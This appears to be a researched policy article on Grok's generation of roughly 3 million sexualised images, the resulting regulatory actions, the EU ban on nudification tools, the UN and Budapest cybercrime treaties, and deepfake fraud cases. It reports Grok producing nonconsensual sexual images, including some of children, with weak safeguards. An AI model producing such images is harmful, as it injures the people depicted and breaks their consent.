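The sample is so large that sampling error would change the estimate of 3 million by only about 1 per cent. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error could put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000. The bigger uncertainty is legal, because "sexualised" includes pictures in bikinis, many of which are probably lawful in many countries.

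### What made X change

Governments responded separately, each under its own law. Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating X in January over sexual deepfakes made with Grok and could fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok (Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026)). The European Commission began an investigation later in January. In November the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).

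X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. No regulator had fined the company over these images by then. Public anger, the blocks and the threat of fines seem to have jointly prompted these changes, and the timing does not show which mattered most. The company says it acted promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

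The changes also did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website.

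The formal cases have been much slower than the public pressure. In early December 2026, the Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act still had no outcome. This EU law makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

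X first responded by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, its first suit against a user (Stanciuc 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Virginia argues that the companies are responsible because they removed standard safeguards. Both the user and the company can be at fault, but only the company could have stopped most of the sexualised images, which Grok produced at a rate of 190 a minute.

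### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban, part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, covers any system built for this purpose. It also covers a general image tool if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

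The second test seems to describe Grok in January quite well. But for adults, the law covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures would probably fall outside it. Like the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes, the ban on use does not apply to private individuals at home. Criminal law has to deal with them, and a separate directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make sharing such deepfakes a crime.

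AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, had warned that a broad ban could harm open-source developers who take proper precautions. The safeguards test addresses part of that concern, but it leaves open which safeguards count as adequate when anyone can download a model and remove them.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The one site no longer online was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but this is the pattern one would expect if it puts little pressure on sites outside the EU.

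Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new law or better enforcement of the Digital Services Act. As written, the Act was probably enough to deal with Grok. But it covers platforms and search engines, not standalone nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out, so the new ban on nudification does fill a gap.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

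Two treaties could help police pursue offenders abroad. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

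The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and is open to countries outside Europe. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

| | UN convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | No | Since 2004 |
| United States | Has not signed | Party |
| China and Russia | Signed, not ratified | Not parties |
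| Fraud | Includes deceiving a person online | Manipulating data or computer systems |
| Sexual images of children | Offence | Offence |
| Sharing intimate images of adults | Offence | Not mentioned |
| Sharing electronic evidence | For the treaty's own offences and other serious crimes | For any crime |
| Freezing and confiscating money | Covered | Not covered |

Article 13 of the UN convention makes it a crime to cause someone a loss through deception over a computer system, a definition that fits voice-clone fraud well. Article 14 covers making, sharing and possessing sexual material that shows children. Article 16 covers sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) notes that no earlier international treaty had made this an offence.

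The three states that have ratified the convention are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. According to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Qatar cited Islamic law and its social values in declaring that it is not bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which are all the convention's articles on sexual offences.

### Whether a synthetic picture counts

Article 16 defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" of an adult, made by any means, that shows the person's sexual parts or sexual activity. The scene must have been "private at the time of the recording", and the person must still have had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone shared the image.

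A secretly filmed video of a couple clearly meets this definition. A picture that an AI model generates entirely from a written description probably does not. The words "by any means" might stretch to cover an image generator, but there was no real scene that could have been private at the time. A holiday photo that Grok has edited to make the person look undressed is a slightly closer case because it starts from a real recording. But the original photo showed a clothed person, and often the victim had already made it public.

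Governments can go further in their own laws, and many do. The gap still affects cooperation, because the UN convention requires states to share evidence of offences it does not define only when the crime is serious, meaning it has a maximum sentence of at least four years. Many deepfake offences have a lower maximum. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, allows up to two years in prison for publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult. The Budapest Convention does not mention intimate images, but it may be more useful to victims of sexual deepfakes because its members help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime.

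Article 14 works better for children. It covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under 18 in real or simulated sexual activity, so the picture need not be a recording. States may limit the offence to material that shows an existing person or visually depicts abuse. A photo of a real schoolgirl altered to show her naked would normally count even under this narrower version, but one altered to show her in a bikini might not.

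### A payment after a video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee sent about $25 million to five bank accounts in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The accounts were in Hong Kong, so the local police could at least approach the banks directly.

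Suppose a clerk at a German company gets a call over an American video service from someone using a clone of the finance director's voice, and sends €400,000 to an account in China. An hour later the real finance director denies having called. The German bank can ask the Chinese bank to return the money, and the police can send an alert through Interpol, the international police organisation. Neither step requires a cybercrime treaty, but the Chinese bank can refuse the request.

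At this stage, recovering the money depends more on speed than on law. In July 2024 a company in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier in Timor-Leste after a fraudulent email, and noticed the fraud four days later. Police working through Interpol got $39 million of it blocked within two days of the company's report. If the fraudsters had moved the money to other countries, police would have had to make another request for each transfer.

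Keeping the €400,000 frozen is harder. A German court order has no force in China, so German prosecutors have to ask the Chinese authorities to freeze the money and later confiscate it. The UN convention would require its parties to act on such requests, but neither Germany nor China has ratified it. The two countries could use the UN's 2000 treaty on organised crime if a criminal group was behind the fraud. The Budapest Convention would not help with the money even if China belonged to it, because the Council of Europe deals with criminal assets in separate treaties. Eight countries and the EU have signed the newest of these (Council of Europe, 2026).

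The German police also need the video service's records, which show who joined the call and from what internet address. The service may delete them within weeks. Germany and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention, under which every member has a contact point available day and night. The German police can ask the American contact to have the records kept for at least 60 days while prosecutors prepare a formal request, which may take months. If the records lead to a computer in China, the police face the same problem they had with the money. The UN convention would create a similar network with many more countries.

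### Surveillance and the right to refuse

Russia proposed the UN convention, and human rights groups and large technology companies have opposed much of it because they say it gives repressive governments more power to watch people. The treaty requires each party to be able to seize data and collect it in real time. Parties can ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and each government sets its own sentences. A state that imprisons people for five years for criticizing its president could therefore ask another state for a critic's emails.

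Defenders of the treaty reply that no state has to comply with such a request. A party may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its essential interests. It also need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. Article 6 adds that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights.

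This reply works for a critic whose emails are in Canada. It is much weaker for an exile in a country friendly to their home government, because a right to refuse protects nobody if both governments want to cooperate. The right also doesn't limit how a government uses its new powers at home. Outside scrutiny would help, but *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that in January 2026 states failed to agree on how campaign groups may take part in the treaty's meetings.

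The treaty's scope may also widen. Russia originally wanted it to cover "extremism" and "subversion", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, and Propp warns that a UN meeting in January 2027 on a possible additional protocol gives Russia another chance. Governments that have signed can still make ratification depend on the outcome of those talks.

### Why this was easier than weapons

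States agreed on a cybercrime treaty within a few years, while talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade. This is probably mainly because the cybercrime treaty doesn't require any government to give up something it wants to keep. Armies value autonomous weapons, but hardly any government openly defends fraud or child abuse, and every country has victims. Most signatories already punish most of these acts. Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, notes that Russia's and China's allies signed alongside their adversaries.

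The procedure also helped, because the negotiators sought consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds majority, so no single state had a veto. In August 2024 they voted down Iran's attempts to delete human rights clauses. In the weapons talks, one objection would have kept such clauses out.

However, governments' interests only partly overlapped. Some wanted help against fraudsters, while others probably also wanted the surveillance powers, and the same text satisfied both. Signing was also much easier than ratifying. In late 2025 Global Initiative wrote that 40 ratifications "should not take long", but a year later there were only three.

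### The companies in between

Even a treaty fully in force would leave much of the work to companies. Police can obtain only the records a company has kept, and they act on one case at a time, whereas a change to Grok's software affected millions of requests at once. A child-protection coalition began at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, but it cannot order a company to change its software or hand over records.

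On the day the EU ban on nudification apps began, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such tools out of their app stores, search results and social networks, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Starting with these companies is sensible because they bring customers to the nudification sites. An anonymous site abroad can ignore the Commission, but it loses many visitors if Google stops listing it. The companies also have European offices and revenue that a regulator can fine.

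The drawback is that a few American companies then largely decide how well a European law works, and people in small markets may get less protection because their regulators cannot threaten Apple with a fine large enough to matter. This pressure also doesn't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer, so the police have to find that person through the account that shared the picture.
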